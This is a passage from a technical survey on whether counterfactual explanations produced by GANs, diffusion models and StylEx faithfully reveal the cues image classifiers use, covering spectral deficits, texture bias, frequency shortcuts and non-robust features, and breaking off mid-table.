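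Durall and colleagues described the spectral failure as independent of the architecture. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, disputed this with counterexamples. They changed only the last upsampling step in three of the same kinds of GAN. Of 24 versions with interpolation in that step, 22 had spectra that decayed like those of real photographs, while every version with zero insertion failed. Image quality, measured by FID, stayed comparable. A detector trained on the original GANs' faces recognised at most 0.48% of the faces from the interpolating versions as generated. Durall and colleagues had proposed an extra spectral loss as a remedy, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues noticed that the published code for it already used interpolation in the last step, so it is unclear how much the extra loss contributed.

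These results refute the claim that convolutional generators cannot match the average spectrum, although Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not say that their change always works. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, but Schwarz and colleagues still found too much power at the highest frequencies of its images. A classifier using only the spectrum detected StyleGAN2's faces with 99% accuracy, which fell to 94% after they fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with an additional discriminator for the spectrum. On pictures of dogs, the same fine-tuning reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 66% but worsened FID from 7.4 to 12.1.

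For traversals, a matching spectrum is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The averaged spectrum gives the power at each frequency, but not where in the image the detail appears or whether the latent code controls it. Very different images can have the same averaged spectrum. In the ten-image experiment, the additional discriminator brought the spectrum closer to that of the originals, but the images looked worse.

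### Missing objects

Generators also leave out things that are large and easy to see. Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real bedroom images. They compared the two sets on the average area of each class and on how the areas varied together, then combined the differences into a single distance. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. Between two samples of real bedrooms, it was 5.57. StyleGAN was the closest of the three to the real images, but it still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

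Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the church generator dropped people. Failure to find the right latent code does not fully explain the omissions either, because the inversion method reconstructed the generator's own images with over 99% accuracy. Sometimes the generator replaced an object with one it could generate. When Bau and colleagues used a bedroom generator to reconstruct a photograph of a dining room, a table with a white tablecloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet.

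### Absent, frozen and tied properties

A property of real images can be absent from a generator's images, fixed at one value, or able to vary only together with another property. The three-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ + 20x₃ shows how each of these failures can hide a cue. As before, x₁ is shape and x₂ is texture, and the traversal starts from the real image (1, 0.5, 0), which has a logit of 3.

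| Texture is | Generator g(z) | Logit of the starting copy | Logit along the traversal | Prediction flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (z, 0, 0) | 1 | z | z = 0 |
| Frozen | (z, 0.5, 0) | 3 | z + 2 | z = −2 |
| Tied to shape | (z, 0.5z, 0) | 3 | 3z | z = 0 |

The first row covers the earlier example, where the copy's lower logit is at least a warning sign. The grey shirt and the church visitors are failures of this kind.

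An absent property is mathematically the same as one frozen at zero, but a property frozen at another value is harder to notice. Here the copy is exact, so comparing f(x) with f(g(z*)) reveals no problem. The texture is visible in every image and adds 2 to every logit. Because it never changes, the traversal doesn't show that it affects the prediction, and the shape has to change three times as far before the prediction flips. Comparing logits on more photographs would expose the failure. For example, the real image (1, −0.5, 0) has a logit of −1, while its closest copy has a logit of 3. A standard GAN trained on retinal photographs produced only healthy eyes, which means it had frozen the property a diagnostic classifier is meant to detect.

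When texture is tied to shape, the logit changes by 3 for each unit of z, and only 1 of that comes from shape. A viewer who cannot see the texture will attribute the whole change to shape, and even one who sees both properties change cannot tell which the classifier uses. The two effects can also cancel. With g(z) = (z, 0.5 − 0.25z, 0), the logit is always 2, so the classifier seems to respond to neither property.

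Khayatkhoei and Elgammal derived a correlation between filter responses at neighbouring frequencies, which makes those frequencies change together. Training data can also cause properties to change together. If older people in the photographs wear glasses more often, the generator may add glasses whenever it makes a face older. To separate such properties, a researcher has to change one without the other, which may require a different generator or editing the photograph directly.

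### Diffusion models and the autoencoders of latent diffusion

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. The average spectra of these images are often closer to those of photographs than early GAN spectra were. *CAMME* (2025), a paper on deepfake detection, reports that images from the diffusion models ADM and GLIDE have spectra closely resembling those of real images, whereas GAN spectra are more fragmented and spread into higher frequencies. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) found a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the spectral features of diffusion images and those of their training images, except for the high-frequency components. Strong components dominate a cosine similarity, so it can be high even when weak components have large relative errors.

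Comparing each frequency band separately gives a less favourable result. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that diffusion images differ steadily more from photographs as frequency increases, though more denoising steps reduce this difference.

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much fine detail is missing from the images of DeCo, a recent text-to-image model that generates pixels directly. The spectral slope α was 2.59 across 30,000 DeCo images, compared with about 2.19 for real photographs. At these slopes, a tenfold increase in frequency reduces power about 390-fold in DeCo's images and 155-fold in photographs, so DeCo's fine detail has only about 40% of the power it should have relative to the coarse structure.

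Lin and colleagues restored missing fine detail by continuing DeCo's training with a GAN discriminator. This brought α to 2.24, raised the share of power above 0.25 cycles per pixel from 2.1% to 3.9%, and improved FID from 33.27 to 28.59. They also sharpened the original model's images until the spectrum matched that of the improved model, but this only lowered FID to 32.3 at best, so having the right amount of fine detail does not guarantee that the detail itself is right.

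Many image generators use latent diffusion, which runs the diffusion process on an autoencoder's compressed code. The decoder then turns the finished code into pixels, so the model cannot produce anything the decoder cannot. Lin and colleagues sent small changes through the decoder of one such model, PixArt-α, and found the high-frequency response 3.5 to 11 times weaker. If the singular values of the decoder's Jacobian are smaller by the same factor in those directions, a plain gradient step changes fine detail 12 to 121 times less, because the step depends on their squares. The training that had worked for DeCo added almost no high-frequency power to the two latent models they tried.

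How much an autoencoder loses depends on its design. *DA-VAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder with a base code that mostly holds low frequencies and a separate code for detail. When the detail code is set to zero, the reconstructions are too smooth. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in the Flux family, autoencoders whose codes have more channels reconstruct images better. Starting a traversal from a photograph adds a further loss, because it requires first finding the noise from which the diffusion model would produce that photograph. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) documents that images made through this kind of inversion lack high-frequency energy.

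Some of the missing detail is coarse enough to see. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets of 100,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, newer models tended to produce worse classifiers, even though their images looked better. Classifiers trained on generated images fell much further behind those trained on photographs when they were restricted to 9-by-9-pixel patches, which contain mainly texture, than when they were trained on depth maps, which contain only structure. The researchers had reduced the images from at least 512 pixels across to 256, which removes the finest detail, so the faulty texture must also include coarser patterns. More detailed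 prompts improved the results but did not close the texture gap. This comparison addresses cues more directly than a spectrum does, because it tests whether generated texture carries the same information about classes as real texture.

Better generators may not remove the problem, because developers have the most reason to correct errors that people notice. *CSFlow* (2026) adapts the training of an image generator to the sensitivity of human vision at different spatial frequencies. The spectral error fell at every frequency, but it fell most between 1/32 and 1/8 cycles per pixel, where human sensitivity is high, and least at the lowest and highest frequencies. A classifier may not be sensitive to the same frequencies as people are.

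Current generators therefore still omit or distort properties of real images, mainly texture and fine detail, but it is no longer safe to assume a particular defect without measuring it. In pixel-space diffusion, a missing texture may be improbable rather than impossible if sampling adds no randomness after the initial noise, because that noise has as many numbers as the image, as in a normalizing flow. In latent diffusion, the decoder limits the possible images more strictly. Comparing a classifier's logits on photographs before and after encoding and decoding, without any diffusion, shows how much the information the autoencoder loses matters to that classifier.

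## Whether classifiers use what generators leave out

A property missing from generated images makes a traversal misleading only if the classifier responds to that property. If a generator blurs the weave of a shirt, but the logit is the same with or without the weave, the blur doesn't make the traversal misleading. To study what classifiers respond to, researchers have mostly altered photographs, without using generators, and observed how the output changes.

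### When shape and texture disagree

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image classifiers, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.) They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to combine them into 1,280 pictures across 16 classes. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

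People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 classes. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. These percentages exclude the many pictures that people or networks assigned to a third class, often because the repainting had made them hard to recognise.

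The preference for texture depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, small patches contain a lot of information about the class. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which cannot relate distant parts of a picture, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. When the same design was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure was 10.0%.

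### When one property is weakened

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture class. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues also object to the forced choice, because the cue that determines the answer when shape and texture conflict may just be the more noticeable one. It need not be the cue a classifier depends on in ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

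They therefore weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each 224-pixel-wide picture into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 75 or 37 pixels wide, and shuffling the pieces. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the altered pictures, which came from 800 photographs in 16 classes. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for people and for five of the networks.

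| Classifier | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. The 6-by-6 shuffle is their best evidence. Each piece keeps its texture, so shuffling should hardly affect a classifier that uses only texture, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy. They acknowledge that part of that loss may come from the artificial edges between the pieces.

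Their result for texture is less reassuring than it looks, because the bilateral filter removed only about half of the texture. By their own measurements, 55% of the local variance and 49% of the high-frequency energy remained. Most of the photographs were also easy, because the researchers had chosen the ones a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Even so, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%.

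The results of both experiments can hold for the same classifier. The three-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ + 20x₃, where x₁ is shape and x₂ is texture, gives a logit of 5 for the real image (1, 1, 0), in which shape and texture agree. Reversing the texture gives (1, −1, 0), with a logit of −3, so the prediction follows texture when the two conflict. Removing half of the texture lowers the logit to 3, and removing all of it lowers it to 1, so the prediction stays the same. This classifier would therefore look heavily biased towards texture in a cue-conflict test but lose no accuracy on such images in a suppression test.

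The change in the logit matters for a traversal even when the prediction stays the same. A copy of (1, 1, 0) without texture starts at a logit of 1, and its prediction flips once shape has fallen by 1, whereas the real image's prediction flips only once shape has fallen by 5. The accuracy figures in the table therefore understate how much a missing texture can distort a traversal.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count contours within a small area as local shape. The folds of elephant skin that determined how the cat picture was classified could belong in either category. VAEs and GANs mostly lose fine detail,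 which is closer to what the bilateral filter removes. A generator may well be able to reproduce the coarser patterns that determined the classification in many of the conflicts.

On this evidence, the loss of fine texture is a serious problem for explaining older or simply trained networks and a smaller one for recent networks. How serious it is also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of aerial and satellite images, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, resemble textures. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five. On medical images, the effect was moderate for tissue slides and blood cells and small for photographs of retinas and skin, while removing colour caused a substantial loss in most of the collections that had colour. A generator that blurs is therefore likely to work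 less well for studying a land-use classifier than for studying a classifier of dogs and cats.

### High frequencies

Smoothing weakens detail at many scales at once. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) separated detail more sharply by decomposing each picture into waves, dividing the waves at a chosen frequency and rebuilding one picture from each group. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and in the main demonstration they divided the waves at 12 cycles per picture, or 0.375 cycles per pixel.

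"High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks" shows eight test photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from their high frequencies alone but incorrectly from their low frequencies alone. To a person, the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the photograph, while the high-frequency version shows almost nothing. If a generator reproduced only the frequencies below the cutoff, its copies of these photographs would look right to a person, but the ResNet-18 would misclassify them.

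Wang, Wu and colleagues picked the photographs to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it occurs. A further experiment suggests that high frequencies are rarely enough on their own. The researchers trained new networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on complete photographs. With the cutoff at 0.375 cycles per pixel, the low-frequency network reached a test accuracy of 75.2%. The high-frequency network reached 10.0%, no better than guessing, although it had learned 98.0% of its training pictures. Lowering the cutoff to 0.125 cycles per pixel, which puts much coarser detail in the high-frequency group, raised that group's test accuracy to 20.0%.

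The comparison puts the high-frequency networks at a disadvantage, because the complete photographs contained strong low frequencies that were absent from their training images. A network trained on both low and high frequencies can still use the high ones to improve a decision based mainly on the low ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn the low frequencies first and add the high ones later to increase their accuracy on the training set.

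Losing high frequencies can also raise a score. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed them from 5,000 photographs and tested an object detector on the results. Its overall performance fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on the standard measure, but it recognised some objects better in 1,684 of the photographs. The detail a generator leaves out can therefore raise or lower the logit at the start of a traversal.

### Frequency shortcuts

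A classifier may depend on particular frequencies for one class and not for another. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that a classifier uses to recognise a specific class. They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the classifier's loss. They then kept the top 5% and filtered the test pictures of every class down to that set. If the classifier still recognises the original class and also begins to assign other pictures to it, those frequencies are enough to trigger the prediction.

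A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes showed the clearest frequency shortcut for zebras. With only the zebra frequencies left, it still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 11.8% of the other pictures as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. For container ships, it recognised 54% and mislabelled 18.9% of the other pictures. It recognised no wagons, so it had no such shortcut for them. The method selects frequencies whose removal raises the loss, so the classifier also responds to them in complete pictures.

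Zebra photographs have unusually high power at middle and high frequencies, where many generators make errors. The same ResNet-18 confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. A traversal through a generator that produces weak stripes could therefore suggest that the classifier relies on the animal's body.

But a frequency shortcut can also be based on shape rather than fine detail. When Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained the network with the repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had devised, it developed a shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. Given only the frequencies in that shortcut, the network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats, but it also mislabelled 54.7% of the other pictures as Siamese cats. A generator that reproduces shapes accurately could reveal this shortcut.

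Testing frequencies one at a time would take an estimated 8,500 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced the time to 220 hours. They divided the spectrum into large blocks, tried many random selections of 60% of the blocks and kept the selections with the lowest loss for each class. They then repeated this with smaller blocks. Six rounds leave about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

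They found frequency shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers, and most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. For many classes, however, the networks made almost no correct predictions from the selected frequencies alone. On new test sets, the shortcuts helped when the images kept their textures and hurt on sketches, cartoons and other renditions. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary photographs while relying heavily on a texture that a generator might omit.

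### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A person can usually see a texture by looking closely. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use patterns that people cannot perceive, and that these patterns are present in real photographs.

They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

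$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an adversary can make within a permitted set Δ, usually one containing only changes too small to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an adversary can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose a faint pattern of stripes has strength +0.05 in every cat picture and −0.05 in every dog picture. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, but an adversary who can change its strength by 0.1 can give every cat picture the dog value and every dog picture the cat value. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not penalize a classifier for using the pattern.

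The pattern's strength has a variance of only 0.0025, so a VAE whose decoder assumes more noise than that would tend to drop it. Non-robust features are weak in the pixels by definition, so they are among the properties a generator is most likely to lose.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data by building a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a new class at random, for example cat. They then changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the picture a cat, and stored it with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Because they chose the labels at random, the visible content of the pictures is practically useless for predicting them, and only the tiny changes connect picture and label. A new classifier trained on this set achieved good accuracy on unaltered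 photographs with their correct labels.

The three-pixel example shows why this result is informative. Suppose the tiny changes had affected only x₃, which is zero in every real image. The new classifier would have learned to predict the label from x₃, so its accuracy on real images would have been no better than chance. The actual classifier did well on real photographs, so at least some of the changes must have used patterns that occur in real photographs and correlate with their true classes. These patterns vary along the data manifold, as texture does in the example, so the classifier's sensitivity to them is not confined to a region that contains no photographs.

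Later papers question how far this explanation reaches:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A generator would then be more likely to draw the relevant part, though perhaps not accurately enough.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard of usefulness. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.
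- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a further kind of adversarial change, the "adversarial bug", which exploits a blind spot in one particular network and does not add or remove any feature of the data.

Ilyas and colleagues allow for the last possibility and cite an earlier construction of such changes. If a generator excludes the images that trigger a bug, the traversal still correctly describes how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs, but a traversal from a generator that excludes a non-robust feature omits part of the reason the classifier labels those photographs as it does.

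Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that methods that make explanations more readable by imposing assumptions about what an explanation should look like hide features that are predictive for the classifier. Restricting an explanation to a generator's images imposes such an assumption. They conclude that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier unless the classifier is trained differently.

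### Classifiers with a planted cue

These experiments establish what classifiers respond to, but none tests whether a generated explanation would reveal it. A direct test is to train a classifier on data with a known cue, explain its decisions with generated counterfactuals, and check whether the cue appears in them.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues defined a way to score such a test in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). For a property C that is either present or absent, the effect on a classifier f is

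$$\mathbb{E}_g[f(x)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(x)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here *do* means that the researcher sets C directly in the image-generating process g, rather than selecting images that happen to have it. This separates C from properties that usually occur with it, but it also makes C's effect depend on g. If g(z) = (z, 0, 0), the researcher cannot set texture to anything but zero, so the effect of texture is undefined, however strongly the classifier relies on it.

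Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested recovery with a diffusion-based generator. Their method uses a large pretrained network to describe each image as a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in which that description can change. It shifts the description along one direction at a time, within the range found in real images. A diffusion decoder then turns the result back into a picture, which the classifier under study labels. The researchers count a flip only if the classifier's label changes and a second reading of the picture confirms that the intended property changed. Ranking the directions by these verified flips gives a list of the classifier's likely cues.

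They tried this on three classifiers with a known false cue, and the cue appeared near the top of the list each time:

- One classifier had to detect the number 128 in pictures containing several three-digit numbers, and the number 713 was the false cue. These two numbers took the top two places among about 1,000 directions, and no other direction produced a verified flip.
- Another classifier distinguished crocodiles from lizards, with the surrounding scene as the false cue. Two edits to the animal ranked highest, followed by three edits to the scene.
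- The last distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, with a jet of water as the false cue. The jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips.

Verifying the predicted flips changed the ranking of directions. For the boats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" ranked second, with 309 flips predicted from the description alone. Only 4 of these occurred when the researchers generated the images and ran the real classifier on them.

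Three out of three is a good result, but the test favoured the method. Bender and colleagues planted the water jet by selecting training photographs using the same dictionary direction that the method later had to find. They acknowledge that finding it is a check of the ranking rather than a discovery. In general, the method can only find cues that the dictionary describes and the decoder can draw.

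Recovery was less consistent on three other datasets, where Bender and colleagues used a more demanding measure. They retrained each classifier with the counterfactuals and calculated what share of its remaining error disappeared. On average, the share was 77.0% when the cue was the background brightness behind a square, 35.5% when it was a person's sex in a classifier for blond hair, and 35.0% when it was the hospital that supplied a tissue slide in a classifier for tumours. An older diffusion method never flipped the square classifier's prediction, so it removed none of the error there. A slower method that follows the classifier's gradient removed 90.6% of the error for squares, but only 23.4% for blond hair and 22.2% for tumours.

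Most of these experiments used another classifier, trained without the false cue, to judge whether a counterfactual was useful, so they don't show whether a person would spot the cue in the pictures. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) addresses this kind of question with a user study and its own dataset.

Bender and colleagues did not plant a fine texture or a high-frequency pattern in any of these classifiers. The hospitals' slides may differ in colour as well as texture, and the experiment does not separate the two. The method's design suggests that a texture cue would be harder to find. To keep the rest of a picture unchanged, the decoder also receives a code for everything the description leaves out, which Bender and colleagues say includes texture, pose and layout. The edits do not change this code, so texture that is only in the code stays fixed, and the traversal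 does not show whether the classifier uses it.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues have already built data that would suit the missing test. They generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures in four classes and added diagonal waves, from low to high frequency, to one class only. ResNet-18 still recognised that class almost as well after they removed half of the frequency bands, so part of the planted pattern was enough. They did not explain these classifiers with counterfactuals, but a researcher could do so by training a VAE on the same pictures and weakening the planted waves step by step. If the classifier still recognises the class when the VAE no longer reproduces the waves, the VAE's traversals should not show the cue that the classifier uses.

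## Generators trained with the classifier, and changes the viewer cannot see

A generator can omit a cue that nothing in its training made important. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) note that a GAN trained on retinal photographs may not draw the signs of a particular disease, in which case it can't be used to explain a classifier for that disease. Their method, StylEx, includes the classifier in the generator's training. A StylEx traversal can still show only changes the generator can draw, but the classifier now influences which changes those are.

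### How StylEx works

StylEx uses StyleGAN2 as its generator. StyleGAN2 converts a code w into a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, which control its layers. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable property of the image. The classifier C stays fixed. For each training photograph x, StylEx does the following:

1. An encoder E converts x into a code w.
2. The classifier processes x, and StylEx appends its output C(x) to w.
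3. The generator turns w and C(x) into style coordinates, and these into a copy x′ of the photograph.
4. The classifier processes the copy, and the training loss compares C(x′) with C(x).

The encoder and generator train together with a discriminator, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$$

The first two terms come from ordinary StyleGAN2 training. The reconstruction term adds up the pixel difference between x and x′, a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which a neural network computes, and the difference between the codes that E assigns to x and x′. The last term is the classifier loss. If the classifier gives probabilities p for the photograph and p′ for the copy, the loss for two classes is

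$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

which is zero only when p′ = p. Suppose a diseased retina scores 0.98 and the generator leaves out the disease, so that the copy scores 0.02. The loss is then 3.7. If the copy scores 0.90, it is only 0.08. A faint sign of disease hardly affects the pixel difference, but leaving it out is now expensive.

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that affect the classifier. To explain the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier does not label as dogs, moves each coordinate up and down in each image, and records how much the logit for "dog" changes. It averages these changes over the images, ignores any coordinate that raises the logit on average whether it is moved up or down, and selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. It then removes the images on which this change had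 a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, so later coordinates can explain images that earlier ones did not.

For a single photograph, StylEx can rank the selected coordinates by their individual effects, or add changes to them one at a time until the prediction flips. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they flipped the prediction between sick and healthy.

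### The effect of training with the classifier

Lang and colleagues tested six classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. For each classifier, they counted how many of 1,000 random images they could flip by changing at most ten coordinates. They compared the full method with two alternatives that used a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One chose coordinates with AttFind, and the other used an older method that picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

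| Classifier | Older selection, standard generator | AttFind, standard generator | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Age, as perceived | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gender, as perceived | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

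On faces, nearly all of the improvement came from the search, and training with the classifier added less than one percentage point. A generator can hardly make convincing faces without varying hair, glasses and beards, so the standard StyleGAN2 already produced enough of the variation that the classifiers responded to.

For the retinal classifier, by contrast, Lang and colleagues found that the standard generator's images had all collapsed into the healthy class, so no search could have found a change that flipped the classifier's decision. They give a similar explanation for the leaves, where the signs of disease are also subtle and confined to small areas. For cats and dogs, even the full method flipped only a quarter of the images with ten changes, because the animals differ in so many ways. With 40 changes, it flipped 94%.

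These results are good evidence that a generator's omissions can make an explanation impossible, and that the classifier's output can help correct them. They do not show which part of the training is responsible, because Lang and colleagues removed the classifier loss and the extra input C(x) together. The extra input could matter a great deal, because StylEx computes each style coordinate from w and C(x). A coordinate can therefore carry the classifier's score directly, and changing it may alter whatever the generator has learned to associate with a high score.

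### Why a high flip rate is limited evidence

Lang and colleagues describe the flip rate as a measure of sufficiency, that is, of whether a set of changes is enough to alter the prediction. A cue can be sufficient without being the reason for most of the classifier's decisions.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define sufficiency and necessity as separate probabilities. Let a mean that an attribute is present and â that it is absent, and let y and ŷ be the classifier's positive and negative outputs. Then

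$$\mathrm{SUF} = P(y_{A\leftarrow a}\mid \hat a, \hat y), \qquad \mathrm{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow \hat a}\mid a, y)$$

Sufficiency is the probability that adding the attribute makes a negative output positive, and necessity is the probability that removing it makes a positive output negative.

If a classifier labels a face "old" when it has glasses or grey hair, adding glasses to any face labelled "young" flips the prediction, so the sufficiency of glasses is 1. If ten of 100 people labelled "old" wear glasses, and eight of those ten also have grey hair, removing the glasses changes the prediction for only two, so the necessity of glasses is 0.2. A traversal that adds glasses would flip every face labelled "young", even though only two of the 100 "old" labels depend on glasses.

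Calculating necessity as well as sufficiency would make StylEx's results more informative, but both scores depend on how well the generator isolates the attribute. Alipour and colleagues train a small network to shift the latent code, and the shift changes other attributes along with the intended one. They consider this realistic because attributes often occur together in real faces, but it means that a score for baldness can include the effect of those other changes.

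A flip rate of 100% does not show that the search has found every cue. In the three-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ + 20x₃, a large enough change in shape, x₁, flips the classification of any image. A search that could only change shape would achieve a perfect flip rate without revealing that texture, x₂, has four times the weight. Lang and colleagues also caution that a change can raise the classifier's score for a disease without making the disease more likely, because the classifier may have learned a bias in its training data.

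### How a generator can match the score with a hidden signal

Lang and colleagues also checked whether people could recognise the changes StylEx makes. Participants saw animations of two different attributes and chose the one that matched an example. They were right between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. In another test, everyone used the word "glasses" to describe the top attribute for perceived age.

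The user study shows that each coordinate makes a consistent visible change, and the flip rates show that the coordinates affect the classifier. Neither shows that the visible change causes the effect. A coordinate could also add a pattern too faint to notice, and the classifier might be responding to that.

The three-pixel example shows how training could produce such a pattern. The third pixel, x₃, is zero in every real image, but the classifier gives it a weight of 20. Suppose the generator can draw shape but not texture, and receives the classifier's score f(x) as an input. It could then output

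$$\left(x_1,\; 0,\; \frac{f(x)-x_1}{20}\right)$$

The logit of this copy is x₁ + (f(x) − x₁) = f(x), the same as the original's, so the classifier loss is zero for every photograph. The generator has used the score it received to calculate how much of x₃ to add, without drawing any texture.

Other parts of the training discourage this. The next table compares three copies of the real image (1, 0.5, 0), using only the pixel difference and the classifier loss, weighted equally.

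| Copy | Logit | Pixel difference | Classifier loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture missing, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Hidden signal, (1, 0, 0.1) | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Texture drawn, (1, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

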